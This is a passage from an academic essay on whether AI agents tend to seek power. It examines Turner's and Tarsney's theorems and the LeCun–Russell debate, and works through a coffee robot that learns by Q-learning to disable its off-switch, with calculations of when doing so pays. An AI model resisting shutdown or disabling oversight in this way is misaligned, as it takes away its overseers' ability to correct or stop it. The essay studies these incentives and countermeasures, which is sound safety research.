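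Thorstad makes this objection with what he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this is true, in which case engineers have an easy way to make the machine harmless, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as roughly the same. In that case, the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent will do, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't tell us much either.

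A defender can reply that the colours of a status light are nearly the same outcome, while a running robot can bring about outcomes that really differ. Turner's 2019 paper suggests this kind of reasoning, in which we ask what the environment would have to be like for most goals not to favour avoiding shutdown, and then whether it is like that. The reply is reasonable, and I expect most real environments to offer a running machine more than a stopped one. But this is a judgement about which differences matter to the agent, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

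Thorstad also doubts that considering rearranged rewards helps much in predicting how any actual agent behaves. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, its favourite state in one room at 2, and its favourite in another room at 1. It will shut itself down because it acts on those values, even though it would stay on if we swapped the 3 with either of the other numbers. The number of rearrangements that favour staying on matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. That depends on how engineers choose rewards, which they don't do by shuffling numbers among states, and on what training does with those rewards.

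Turner partly anticipated this in 2019, when he wrote that the concern is not that people will build agents with randomly selected goals. If most reward functions lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown, then engineers need a specific reason to think that theirs is an exception. It is sensible to expect engineers to provide that evidence, but the argument doesn't give the probability that a particular robot will avoid its off switch.

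People also sometimes read more into the theorems than they cover. Thorstad points out that Turner and his colleagues argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The Bit Universe is the more relevant model for the claim about resources.

### When power predicts a choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is right in the convergence thesis without assuming rewards at every step. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. An agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries it could bring about from there, where a lottery assigns each outcome a probability. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goals, except that it isn't indifferent between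 all the outcomes.

If one position offers every lottery that a second offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could normally get the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

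Most real choices aren't like this, because each opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof compares two positions. With four outcomes, an agent in position A can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

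Whether position A or B is more powerful depends on what the agent values. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless chooses A, because its expected utility is 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless chooses B, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2, compared with 1/3 from A.

Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please". It is already likely to get something it likes, so it mainly wants power that protects it against the worst outcome. The second agent is hard to please and wants power that brings about the best outcome. Premise 1 describes the first agent fairly well, but the second would seek power even if its situation could hardly get worse.

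Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the goal. It is much less useful when even the most powerful agents face strong rivals and seeking power is risky. A coffee robot will never come close to absolute power, so we need to know its rewards to predict which corridor it takes.

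### Agents that don't find the best policy

Turner's main theorems concern optimal policies, however an agent finds them, so they apply equally to a planner and to a learner that reaches an optimal policy by trial and error. They don't cover a learner that never reaches one. Turner and his colleagues acknowledge in the final version of their paper that learned policies are rarely optimal.

They also point out that the definition of POWER can give odd results for limited agents. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach two permanent states, or right, where it can easily reach one. Two more permanent states lie to the right, but reaching each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that explores at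 random will almost never find them.

By the official definition, going right gives more POWER because three permanent states lie that way, but going left gives more to an agent that knows only the easy actions. A second version of POWER therefore uses the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that knows about three of the permanent states gets 3/4, and one that knows about all five gets 5/6. Under this version, a trial-and-error learner's power depends on what it has discovered so far.

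*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and covers any procedure that takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings reliably turns a choice from the first set into a choice from the second.

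A version of Pac-Man with three possible outcomes illustrates this: a ghost kills him, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that picks the best outcome chooses death in two of these cases and fruit in the other four. The counts are the same for an agent that picks the worst outcome. Both agents are retargetable, because swapping the utilities changes what they choose. An agent that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the utilities doesn't affect its choice.

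The general theorem concerns a decision procedure whose settings determine which of two sets of outcomes it favours. If every setting that favours the first set has n rearrangements that favour the second, and these rearrangements never coincide, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour the second set as the first. The proof relies only on counting settings, so the theorem can apply even if the procedure has no model of the world and has never encountered a threat.

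Turner and Tadepalli apply this to a simple trial-and-error learner in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The learner tries five possible first moves, estimates the reward for each, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. For every arrangement of the rewards that leads it to choose "down", at least four lead it to choose one of the other moves.

But suppose the character dies unless it goes down. A learner that cares only about the reward for its first move will then usually choose a move that kills it, because four of the five moves are fatal. If the rewards instead depend on where the character ends up much later, most reward functions make it optimal to go down and survive. Retargetability leads to power-seeking only if the settings steer the agent towards later outcomes and having power makes more of those outcomes available. So the agent must again be farsighted, but it still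 doesn't need foresight.

A learner must also be able to reach those outcomes. DQN, a trial-and-error algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room of the game, so changing its rewards can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a learner that can explore three more rooms and is rewarded for the items it holds at the end. If it stays in the first room, its reward for the key there must be larger than its reward for the sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more prone to seek power.

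Thorstad's objection still applies to retargetability arguments, which count possible settings without showing which ones engineers are likely to use. These arguments also leave open whether a trained agent pursues the reward it was trained on. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended Turner's approach to trained agents in 2023. Tarsney lists their result among theorems that assume a good deal about the situations an agent faces, and also assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards or has been trained to do so.

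A network trained to maximise reward won't necessarily do so, as Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote citing Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues there that reward changes a network during training, and so affects how it will behave in new situations, but doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward in them. So even if most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that most trained networks will avoid it.

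The warning applies differently to a lookup table, which has only its initial values for a corridor the robot has never seen, whereas a network may produce unexpected behavior there based on what it learned elsewhere. If a robot that uses a table regularly avoids the off-switch, those initial values and the rewards it received while learning must explain why.

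## How trial and error can stand in for foresight

According to Premise 2, an agent responds to future threats only if it anticipates them. In September 2019, several prominent researchers argued on Facebook about a closely related question, whether a machine could come to protect itself without a survival instinct. The argument began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. They wrote that natural selection gave animals their survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so these systems had no need to develop the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

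In a thread preserved in the blog post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell replied with a toy version of the coffee robot. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" has some probability, "however small", of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the optimal solution necessarily includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

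LeCun said he understood this but thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives. He pointed out that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so someone can turn it off then. He also said designers would put safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add more. If all that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine to stop it.

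Zador questioned whether pressing a button to switch off the human is optimal. He argued that people might retaliate, or build armed robots to protect themselves from coffee robots, and pressing the button would then put the coffee at risk. He added that an all-powerful robot would have countless gentler options, such as a force field around its off-switch. Russell answered that pressing the button is optimal in the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something he wants to avoid. Zador then compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a correct but unnatural solution.

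Most of this is a disagreement about how people will design machines. Russell is right on the narrower point that pressing can be the best policy for a robot with no survival instinct. But he was talking about the optimal solution, which is the same however the robot finds it. He said later in the thread that we don't need to know how a future system achieves its objectives. We do need to know that to test premise 2, because it says anticipation is the only way to find that solution.

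### What pressing the button is worth

We can check Russell's claim with numbers in a small version of his problem. The robot starts in a state S, holding the coffee. If it chooses "go", someone switches it off on the way with probability p, which ends the episode with no reward. Otherwise, it delivers the cup on that step for a reward of 1. If it chooses "press", it spends the step disabling its off-switch, earns nothing, and moves to a state D, where "go" always succeeds. Russell's button disabled the human instead of the switch, but the arithmetic is the same.

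Write Q(S, go) for the discounted reward that the robot gets on average if it chooses "go" in S, and Q(S, press) for what it gets if it presses first and then delivers the cup:

Q(S, go) = 1 − p

Q(S, press) = 0 + γ × 1 = γ

Pressing is better only if γ > 1 − p. Suppose someone switches the robot off on one trip in ten, so "go" is worth 0.9. If γ is 0.95, pressing is worth 0.95, so the robot does better to press. If γ is 0.85, it does better to go and take the risk. If γ is 0, pressing is worth nothing, because the coffee comes a step too late to count.

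Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if delayed rewards aren't discounted (γ is exactly 1) and pressing doesn't reduce the reward in any other way. With a γ of 0.95, the chance of a switch-off has to be above 5% for pressing to be worthwhile. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, makes the general point. When a goal takes time, an early shutdown reduces how much of it the agent achieves, which follows from the goal itself. But if we know only the direction of this effect, we have found an incentive and can't yet predict what the agent will do.

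Whether Zador's objection holds also depends on how likely it is that pressing the button makes people retaliate and the coffee never arrives. With p at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, "go" becomes the better choice again once that risk exceeds about 5.3%.

LeCun's point that the robot has no reason to protect itself after the delivery holds here, where the robot delivers only one cup. It's less reassuring if the robot goes straight on to the next cup, a switch-off is permanent, and a disabled switch stays disabled. With the same p and γ, never pressing is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.2, while pressing at the start is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19. Pressing becomes the better choice for any γ above about 0.72, so even the robot with a γ of 0.85 should press. For the robot with a γ of 0.95, a switch-off chance of 0.3% is enough to make pressing the better choice.

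LeCun's proposal to put safeguards in the objective works here if the penalty for touching the button is large enough. On the same numbers, the penalty must be above 0.05 in the one-cup problem and above 12.8 for the robot that keeps delivering. In the thread, LeCun cited the fact that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier as an example of how designers correct an objective. Russell took it as an example of a large company choosing the wrong objective to begin with.

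These calculations assume that the person at the switch stops the robot at random. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyses what happens when the person has reasons. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off. If the human decides at random, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. If the human switches the robot off only when the plan is bad, and the robot is unsure whether it is bad, waiting is strictly better. The paper leaves to future work cases where disabling the switch has a disadvantage for the robot, such as the lost step in the coffee problem.

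A simple change to the coffee problem gives a similar result. Suppose that one trip in ten would end with coffee in someone's lap, for a reward of −1, and that people switch the robot off only on those trips. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.9. Disabling it is worth 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.76, because the robot now completes the bad trips too. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* defers because it reasons about what the human's decision reveals, whereas this robot only needs a reward that includes a penalty for spills.

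A robot disabling its off switch is not in itself a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) claims that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions to support conclusions about catastrophe, because it would have to cover situations in which the agent's actions would be catastrophic. The coffee problem doesn't help support those conclusions, but it is useful here because it is small enough to follow a learner through it step by step.

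### Learning to press without a model

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a model-free method that keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. Each number is an estimate of the values above. After every step, the learner corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action in the new state, or zero if the episode is over. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the value currently in the table. The learning rate α is the fraction of this difference added to the current value.

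To apply the formula, the learner needs the state it left, the action, the reward and the state it arrived in, all of which are available once the step is over. It does not need to predict what would happen if the robot did something else.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.95, and every entry in the table starts at zero. The robot usually takes the action with the higher number but sometimes explores. It explores more often here than it normally would, to keep the run short.

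| Episode | What happens | Q(S, go) | Q(S, press) | Q(D, go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes and delivers | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Presses by chance, then delivers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Goes and delivers | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Presses by chance, then delivers | 0.75 | 0.2375 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Goes and delivers | 0.875 | 0.2375 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Presses by chance, then delivers | 0.875 | 0.475 | 0.875 |
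| 7 | Goes, and someone switches it off | 0.4375 | 0.475 | 0.875 |
| 8 | Presses because its number is higher, then delivers | 0.4375 | 0.653 | 0.9375 |

The first press leaves Q(S, press) at zero, because pressing earns no reward and the table still has a zero for the state it leads to. The delivery that follows raises Q(D, go) to 0.5, so the second press raises Q(S, press) to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.2375. The third press raises it to 0.475. In episode 7 someone switches the robot off, which halves Q(S, go). From then on the robot presses the button because Q(S, press) is higher.

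If the robot continues to press, Q(S, press) climbs towards 0.95. Q(S, go) is less steady, because with an α of 0.5 each trip changes it a lot. Five deliveries in a row can raise it from zero to 0.97, and the robot then ignores the button until the next switch-off. A smaller learning rate makes this rarer. Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning reaches the correct values with probability 1 as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. In the coffee problem the correct values are 0.9 for going and 0.95 for pressing, so the robot ends up pressing.

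This robot never predicts that a person will reach for a switch. Its table has only numbers for two actions in S and one in D, with no entry for people or switches. Yet it regularly disables its off-switch, and it wouldn't if nobody ever used the switch. It responds to the threat in the behavioural sense, so premise 2 is false in that sense.

Sutton and Barto's book has another example, in which a learner has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and sometimes falls off because it makes one move in ten at random to explore. A related method called Sarsa updates its value estimates using the action the learner actually takes next, including exploratory ones, so it learns a longer path well away from the edge. Neither learner has a model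 of the grid, but Sarsa still learns to keep a safe distance from a danger that its own random moves create.

Someone could defend premise 2 by counting the learned numbers as a kind of anticipation, since they are estimates of future reward and the low number for "go" reflects the switch-offs. But then simple learners do anticipate threats, and premise 4 is false. If anticipation instead requires predicting the event itself, premise 4 holds but premise 2 is false. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "anticipation", and the coffee robot example rules that out.

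### Four robots at the same switch

Experience, foresight and farsightedness are easier to separate if we compare four robots in the same office, where someone uses the switch on one trip in ten. The first is a planner that has been given a description of the switch but has never encountered it. The second is a Q-learner trained in this office, and the third is a Q-learner trained in an office where nobody ever used the switch. These three have a γ of 0.95. The fourth is a myopic learner trained in this office with a γ of 0. None of the four learns or explores any further.

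| Robot | Value of "go" | Value of "press" | Choice | Trips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner told of the switch | 0.9 | 0.95 | Press | None |
| Q-learner trained with the switch in use | 0.9 | 0.95 | Press | None |
| Q-learner trained with p = 0 | 1 | 0.95 | Go | 1 in 10 |
| Myopic learner trained with the switch in use | 0.9 | 0 | Go | 1 in 10 |

The planner and the Q-learner from the same office have identical numbers. The planner calculated them before its first trip, while the learner needed many trips and lost some cups of coffee.

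LeCun said in the Facebook thread that essentially no AI system of that time was autonomous. He said people trained the systems in advance, after which they carried out the task without regard to the objective and could not spontaneously deviate from what they had learned. The Q-learner from the quiet office behaves this way. Its table has a 1 for "go", and it will walk past the new switch every day, however often someone uses it.

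But the remark doesn't help with the robot that trained where people used the switch. That robot learned to press the button, so it presses it without any spontaneous deviation. A fixed policy offers no protection if the training already included the threat and a way to avoid it.

The myopic learner has lost just as many cups during training, which is why its value for "go" is low. It still doesn't press, because the reward for pressing arrives one step later and the learner gives that step no weight. So a learner can experience a threat many times and still not learn to protect against it.

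### What the learner needs in place of foresight

The threat has to occur often enough during training. If the robot delivers one cup at a time with a γ of 0.95, it learns to press only if people switch it off on more than one trip in twenty. A planner can account for a rare danger that someone describes to it, but a learner has to meet the danger many times before its number for "go" reflects how rare the danger is, and it can't learn from one that destroys it for good. Here the robot keeps its experience of being switched off only as a lower number for "go", so it doesn't need to remember any particular switch-off.

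The learner also has to come across the button by chance. Without exploration, the robot in the run above would never have pressed it. Once a single delivery has made the number for "go" positive, each switch-off halves that number but doesn't bring it down to zero, where the number for "press" still is. The robot would therefore keep choosing "go" even after being switched off a thousand times in a row.

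Exploration solves this easily when disabling the switch takes one button press. If the robot acts at random on one trip in ten and has two actions, it presses the button on about one trip in twenty, so three presses take around sixty trips. If disabling the switch instead took ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, a robot moving at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. A planner could find the sequence by searching its model, without trying any of the moves, so complicated self-protection is much better evidence of foresight than simple self-protection.

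Then credit for the coffee has to get back to the button. Q-learning moves it back one step at a time. In the table, the first press episode raises the value of D, and only the second raises the value of pressing. If ten further moves lay between the button and the reward, the first ten such episodes would leave Q(S, press) at zero. Sutton and Barto describe a faster mechanism called eligibility traces, in which each recent step leaves a fading mark and a reward updates all the marked steps together. But no such mechanism helps a learner with a γ of 0, because no credit then reaches the button.

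Something similar seems to happen in animal brains. Sutton and Barto describe experiments in which Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that pressed a lever for apple juice after a light came on. At first many of the neurons responded to the juice, but after training they responded to the light instead. When the experimenters added a cue one second before the light, the response shifted again, to the new cue. If a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, many of the neurons became less active at about the time the juice usually came.

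This closely matches the bracket in the Q-learning formula, which is positive when a step turns out better than the table's estimate and negative when an expected reward doesn't arrive. The match is imperfect, because when juice came early, the neurons didn't dip at the time it usually came, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that they should. Still, the experiments make it plausible that trial and error in animals also works by passing value back from a reward to whatever comes before it.

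Q-learning has a bias that could push a learner towards power even when power brings no extra reward. Sutton and Barto give an example in which going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many possible actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1, so going left is worse on average. But Q-learning values going left by the highest estimate among those actions, and when there are many noisy estimates, at least one is usually too high by chance. The learner therefore strongly prefers going left at first, and still goes left somewhat too often after hundreds of episodes. Such a learner may favour states with many options even when all of the options are bad. A variant of Q-learning that keeps two separate tables of estimates largely removes the problem.

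### When the button moves

The learner ends up with a habit, which is tied to the circumstances in which it formed. Suppose the maintenance staff move the switch to another panel and put the disabling button beside it. The old button stays in place but does nothing, and the robot has no sensor that can detect the change. When someone tells the planner about the move, it walks to the new panel on its next trip.

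The Q-learner still presses the old button. Each press uses up a step and leaves the one-in-ten risk unchanged, so its policy is now worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, less than the 0.9 it would get by going straight to the desk. If the robot keeps learning with an α of 0.5, it will press the dead button for about ten trips, until someone switches it off. That halves Q(D, go). The next press then lowers Q(S, press) to about 0.71, below the value for "go", and the robot stops pressing the button. It then has no protection unless it finds the new button by chance.

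A robot that has stopped learning will also keep disabling the switch every morning, losing a step each time, even if everyone in the office agrees to leave it alone. It has no defence against a new danger, such as a cleaner who unplugs the charger, because the cleaner has never affected any of the action values in its table.

Ashton and Franklin note that a rule like "do not lie" is hard to communicate to a model-free agent. For the same reason, a written instruction to leave the off-switch alone would be useless with such a robot. To change what the robot does, someone has to change its rewards or its table, or limit the actions it can take.

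A planner will press the dead button too if it can't see that the switch has moved and nobody tells it. But once someone tells it, it can change course at once, like the driver with the map.

### A test from animal learning

Psychologists' standard test of whether an animal is acting from habit is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used on their rats. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, which models the effect, adds some details of the usual procedure. Experimenters can put the animals off the food by feeding them until they are full of it, instead of making them ill. A control group goes through the same procedure with a different food. In the final session, pressing the lever no longer produces any food.

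Withholding the food at the end is essential. If the lever still delivered food, an animal acting from habit would press it, taste food it now dislikes, and learn to press less. It would soon look like an animal that had worked out the consequences in advance. Without the food, an animal can connect the lever with the change only by combining the fact that pressing gives this food with the fact that this food is now bad.

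*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version. Before the test, mice had 45 minutes to drink a nutritional drink, in either the flavour they had earned by pressing or another flavour. Each mouse was tested both ways. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other one. They drank similar amounts in both conditions, so a difference in fullness can't explain the result.

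The test also works on software. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates an agent that earns a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then entering the place where the food arrives. After some training, the food is paired with poison and becomes worth −1, and the simulation measures how the agent responds.

To run it on the coffee robot, an experimenter would first train the robot until it regularly disables the off-switch. She would then place it directly in state D, without letting it press anything, and make deliveries from there fail, for example by putting the desk behind a door that locks whenever the off-switch is disabled. After enough failed trips, Q(D, go) would be close to 0. She would then return the robot to S.

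A planner that has learned about the door also knows that pressing leads to D, so it calculates that pressing is now worth 0. Going is worth 0.9, so it goes. The Q-learner has updated its value for D, but it still presses, because its value for pressing in S stays at 0.95 until it presses the button again. If it keeps learning at a rate of 0.5, pressing once lowers that value to 0.475 and it stops pressing, so the experimenter has to look at the first choice or switch off learning before the test.

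An agent can fail the test without acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. An animal that still likes the food still has a reason to press. Adams and Dickinson had a good check on this. By the last session before the test, none of the rats they had made sick would eat the pellets. An experimenter with a robot would likewise want to confirm that it has registered the locked door. Otherwise, a planner with an outdated model would press the button and appear to be acting from habit.

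The test shows only what controls the behavior now, so a habit may have begun with foresight. Sutton and Barto describe a theory by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan in which animals use both planning and stored values, and act on whichever is more trustworthy at the time. In the theory, planning is more reliable when the animal has little experience, and stored values catch up later. A robot built this way could disable its switch the first time because it predicted what would happen, and the five-hundredth time because pressing had always worked.

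### Is the habit a kind of seeking?

The trained Q-learner regularly keeps itself running, so it seeks power in the behavioural sense. It would seek power in the motivational sense only if it pressed because it represents staying on as a means to delivering coffee. Psychologists make a similar distinction. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, animals seem to perform goal-directed actions with a representation of the goal in memory, while habits may eventually lead to the goal but run without that representation.

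The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* suggests that the line between goal-directed systems and others may match the division between planners and model-free learners. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose earlier writing the post discusses, replied that he sees a smooth spectrum. He said that strong model-free systems such as AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, still seem fairly goal-directed. Even a program that gets out of mazes by always following the right-hand wall seemed somewhat goal-directed to him, though it is hard to find a model in it. But AlphaStar is a large neural network, which may have learned to plan, and the wall-following program seems goal-directed mainly because somebody chose a rule that works.

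Ashton and Franklin go further than Shah and argue that model-free agents can have intent. One of their arguments is that if we say an agent intends an outcome, consistency requires us to say it also intends whatever it has to bring about on the way. Their example is a recommender system that maximises engagement. If it can only do this by changing what its users like, it may intend that change. By the same argument, a robot rewarded for coffee would intend to disable its switch.

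The principle fits the coffee robot less well than the recommender, because disabling the switch isn't strictly necessary. Nine trips in ten succeed without it. Ashton and Franklin also discuss Duff's test, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. They suggest a version based on disappointment for a learner with a value function.

The bracket in the Q-learning formula is a reasonable measure of disappointment, so we can apply this test to the robot. Suppose again that the button doesn't work and the robot has no sensor for the switch. When the robot presses the button, the bracket is zero, because the table treats the robot as being in D. If it then delivers the coffee, the bracket is zero again. The bracket turns negative only if someone switches the robot off, and then by the full value of the lost cup. By this test, the robot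 intends to deliver coffee but does not intend to disable anything.

The result changes if the robot can sense whether the switch still works. After pressing a dead button, it is then back in S, and the bracket is 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.95, or about −0.05. This is a small disappointment that the switch is still on, which gives Ashton and Franklin a better case. But it would be odd if adding a simple sensor were enough to turn a habit into an intention.

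Even with the sensor, the −0.05 only marks a drop in expected reward and contains no information that a threat caused it. The robot therefore has no representation of power, or of staying on as useful. It doesn't seek power in the motivational sense, whatever we conclude about intent.

Ashton and Franklin make concessions that support the same conclusion. They grant that a model-free agent can't predict what its actions will change, and they wonder whether they are stretching the idea of belief too far. They conclude that such agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. For the coffee robot, this means that the number 0.95 does little to explain why it presses the button. It does so because of earlier trips, some on which someone switched it off and others on which it happened to press the button first, but the table doesn't record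 those trips.

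## What counts as remembering a threat

Under premise 3, anticipating threats requires remembering earlier ones, so it matters whether the trained coffee robot remembers being switched off. If remembering a threat means having experienced it, the planner that read a notice about the switch is already a counterexample to the premise. But past threats can affect an agent in other ways, and a defender of the premise could count some of them as memory.

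### Four kinds of trace

A recollection is a record of a particular event. The coffee robot would have one if it kept a log with an entry such as "Tuesday, 10:14, short corridor, a man in a grey coat pressed the switch". It could search the log for situations like its current one and see what happened next. If an engineer deleted the log, the robot could no longer do this, but it would keep anything it had already learned from the entries.

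A running memory holds facts about the current episode that the robot can no longer observe. Suppose the robot hears someone enter the corridor behind it and then turns a corner. As long as it remembers that, it can wait in a side room until the person has passed. If it loses the memory halfway through the trip, it carries on as if the corridor were empty, but the loss doesn't affect tomorrow's trips.

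Learned weights and value tables store the combined effect of many events. For example, repeated switch-offs lowered the robot's value for "go" until it pressed the disabling button instead. If an engineer resets the table to zeros, the robot stops avoiding the switch and has to lose more cups before it learns to avoid it again. A planner's model can hold a similar summary, such as a one-in-five chance that someone will stop the robot in the short corridor.

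The last kind of trace is a record outside the individual, in genes, training data, a notice on the wall or a designer's choices. An engineer who has seen a robot fall downstairs might give the next one a low starting value for the landing, so that it avoids the stairs without having fallen. Destroying the engineer's notes doesn't affect a robot that already has the low value, but later robots may be built without it. If the engineer puts up a gate instead, the robot is safe without any trace inside it.

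Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, distinguish several of these traces in simulated jays, which hide food and come back for it later. When they fixed the weights that control where a bird hides food, the simulations matched real birds less well, but only in experiments that seem to involve planning. When they also removed the simulated birds' memory of what was hidden and where, the match got worse in memory experiments too.

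Brain damage can also impair one kind of memory trace and spare another. In the 1950s, surgeons removed part of both temporal lobes from an epileptic patient known as H.M. His reasoning and perception seemed intact, but he had severe difficulty with long-term recall. Running memory still worked in patients with similar damage. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* reports that they could recall short sequences of words as well as other people could after delays of up to 12 seconds.

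People with this kind of amnesia can also learn new skills at a nearly normal rate, according to *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*. The usual explanation is that skills and recollections depend on different memory systems. The paper also discusses a simpler explanation, that a single system learns too slowly to store a one-off event but can still improve a skill over many attempts.

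An experiment on rats is closer to the coffee robot's case. *The Role of the Hippocampus in Avoidance Learning and Anxiety Vulnerability* reports that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that people need for recollection, learned an avoidance response as well as other rats did. They were slower to give it up in the extinction phase, when avoiding no longer served a purpose. The experiment shows that an animal can learn to avoid something without this region. It can't show that the injured rats had lost their recollections, because it is hard to know what a healthy rat recollects.

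### Two robots that recollect nothing

If an engineer deletes every log from the trained Q-learner and leaves only its table, the robot still presses the button, because it chooses its actions using only the table.

If remembering requires recollection, this robot regularly protects itself from a threat that it doesn't remember. A defender of premise 3 could reply that the table is a kind of memory, but then simple learners do remember earlier threats, which contradicts premise 4. The argument has the same problem with "remembering" as it did with "anticipation".

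Suppose a planner loses all its memories every midnight. Each morning it starts with the same floor plan, reads the notice about the short corridor and takes the long one.

If someone takes down the notice overnight, the planner has no reason to expect trouble. The short corridor is now worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, slightly more than the 0.90 for the long one, so the robot switches to it, which it didn't do when the planner's memory was wiped.

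The notice need not be somebody else's memory of a threat, though a defender might say it is. The office manager could have put it up before the first robot arrived, because she had just decided on the policy. In that case no robot has ever been switched off in the building, and the planner learns from the notice only what people intend to do.

The evidence from amnesia gives premise 3 some support. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that amnesic patients who can't remember their past also can't think about their future. People may well use recollections to imagine what could happen to them. But this evidence concerns how human brains produce foresight, and the injury may have damaged brain systems that both abilities share. The planner, by contrast, needs only a map, a probability and enough working memory to compare two routes.

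### Dangers that nothing survives

A robot that falls downstairs and breaks can't learn from the fall. If only the individual that met a danger could learn from it, nothing could learn to fear fatal things by trial and error.

A simulator avoids this problem because resetting the robot doesn't erase its table of learned values. The fall ends that run, but the next run starts with a lower value for the stairs.

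Copies working in parallel can do the same in a real building. Suppose a hundred robots share one table over a network, and the stairs destroy one robot in twenty. About five break on the first day. If each sends a record of its final step before it stops, the other ninety-five soon have a lower value for the stairs, although none of them has fallen.

This works only if the data from the final step reaches the shared table. If broken robots send nothing, the table contains only successful trips, and the stairs look safe. The same could happen with the off-switch. If robots lose their data for a trip whenever someone switches them off, the table looks like one from an office where nobody uses the switch, so the robots don't press the button that disables it.

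Natural selection can make avoiding a danger more common without any record of the deaths it caused. Suppose half the animals in a population inherit a tendency to take a path on which one in ten dies before breeding, and the rest inherit a tendency to avoid it. If the two types are otherwise alike, the type that takes the path makes up about 9% of the population after 22 generations. Engineers could get a similar result by copying the designs of robots that come back and discarding the rest.

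A single robot can also learn from near misses. If slipping on the top step gives it a reward of −1 but does no lasting damage, the value it assigns to approaching the stairs falls, and it may start to avoid them before it has a serious accident. This requires a milder warning before the fatal event, which a switch that permanently cuts the power on the first press doesn't provide.

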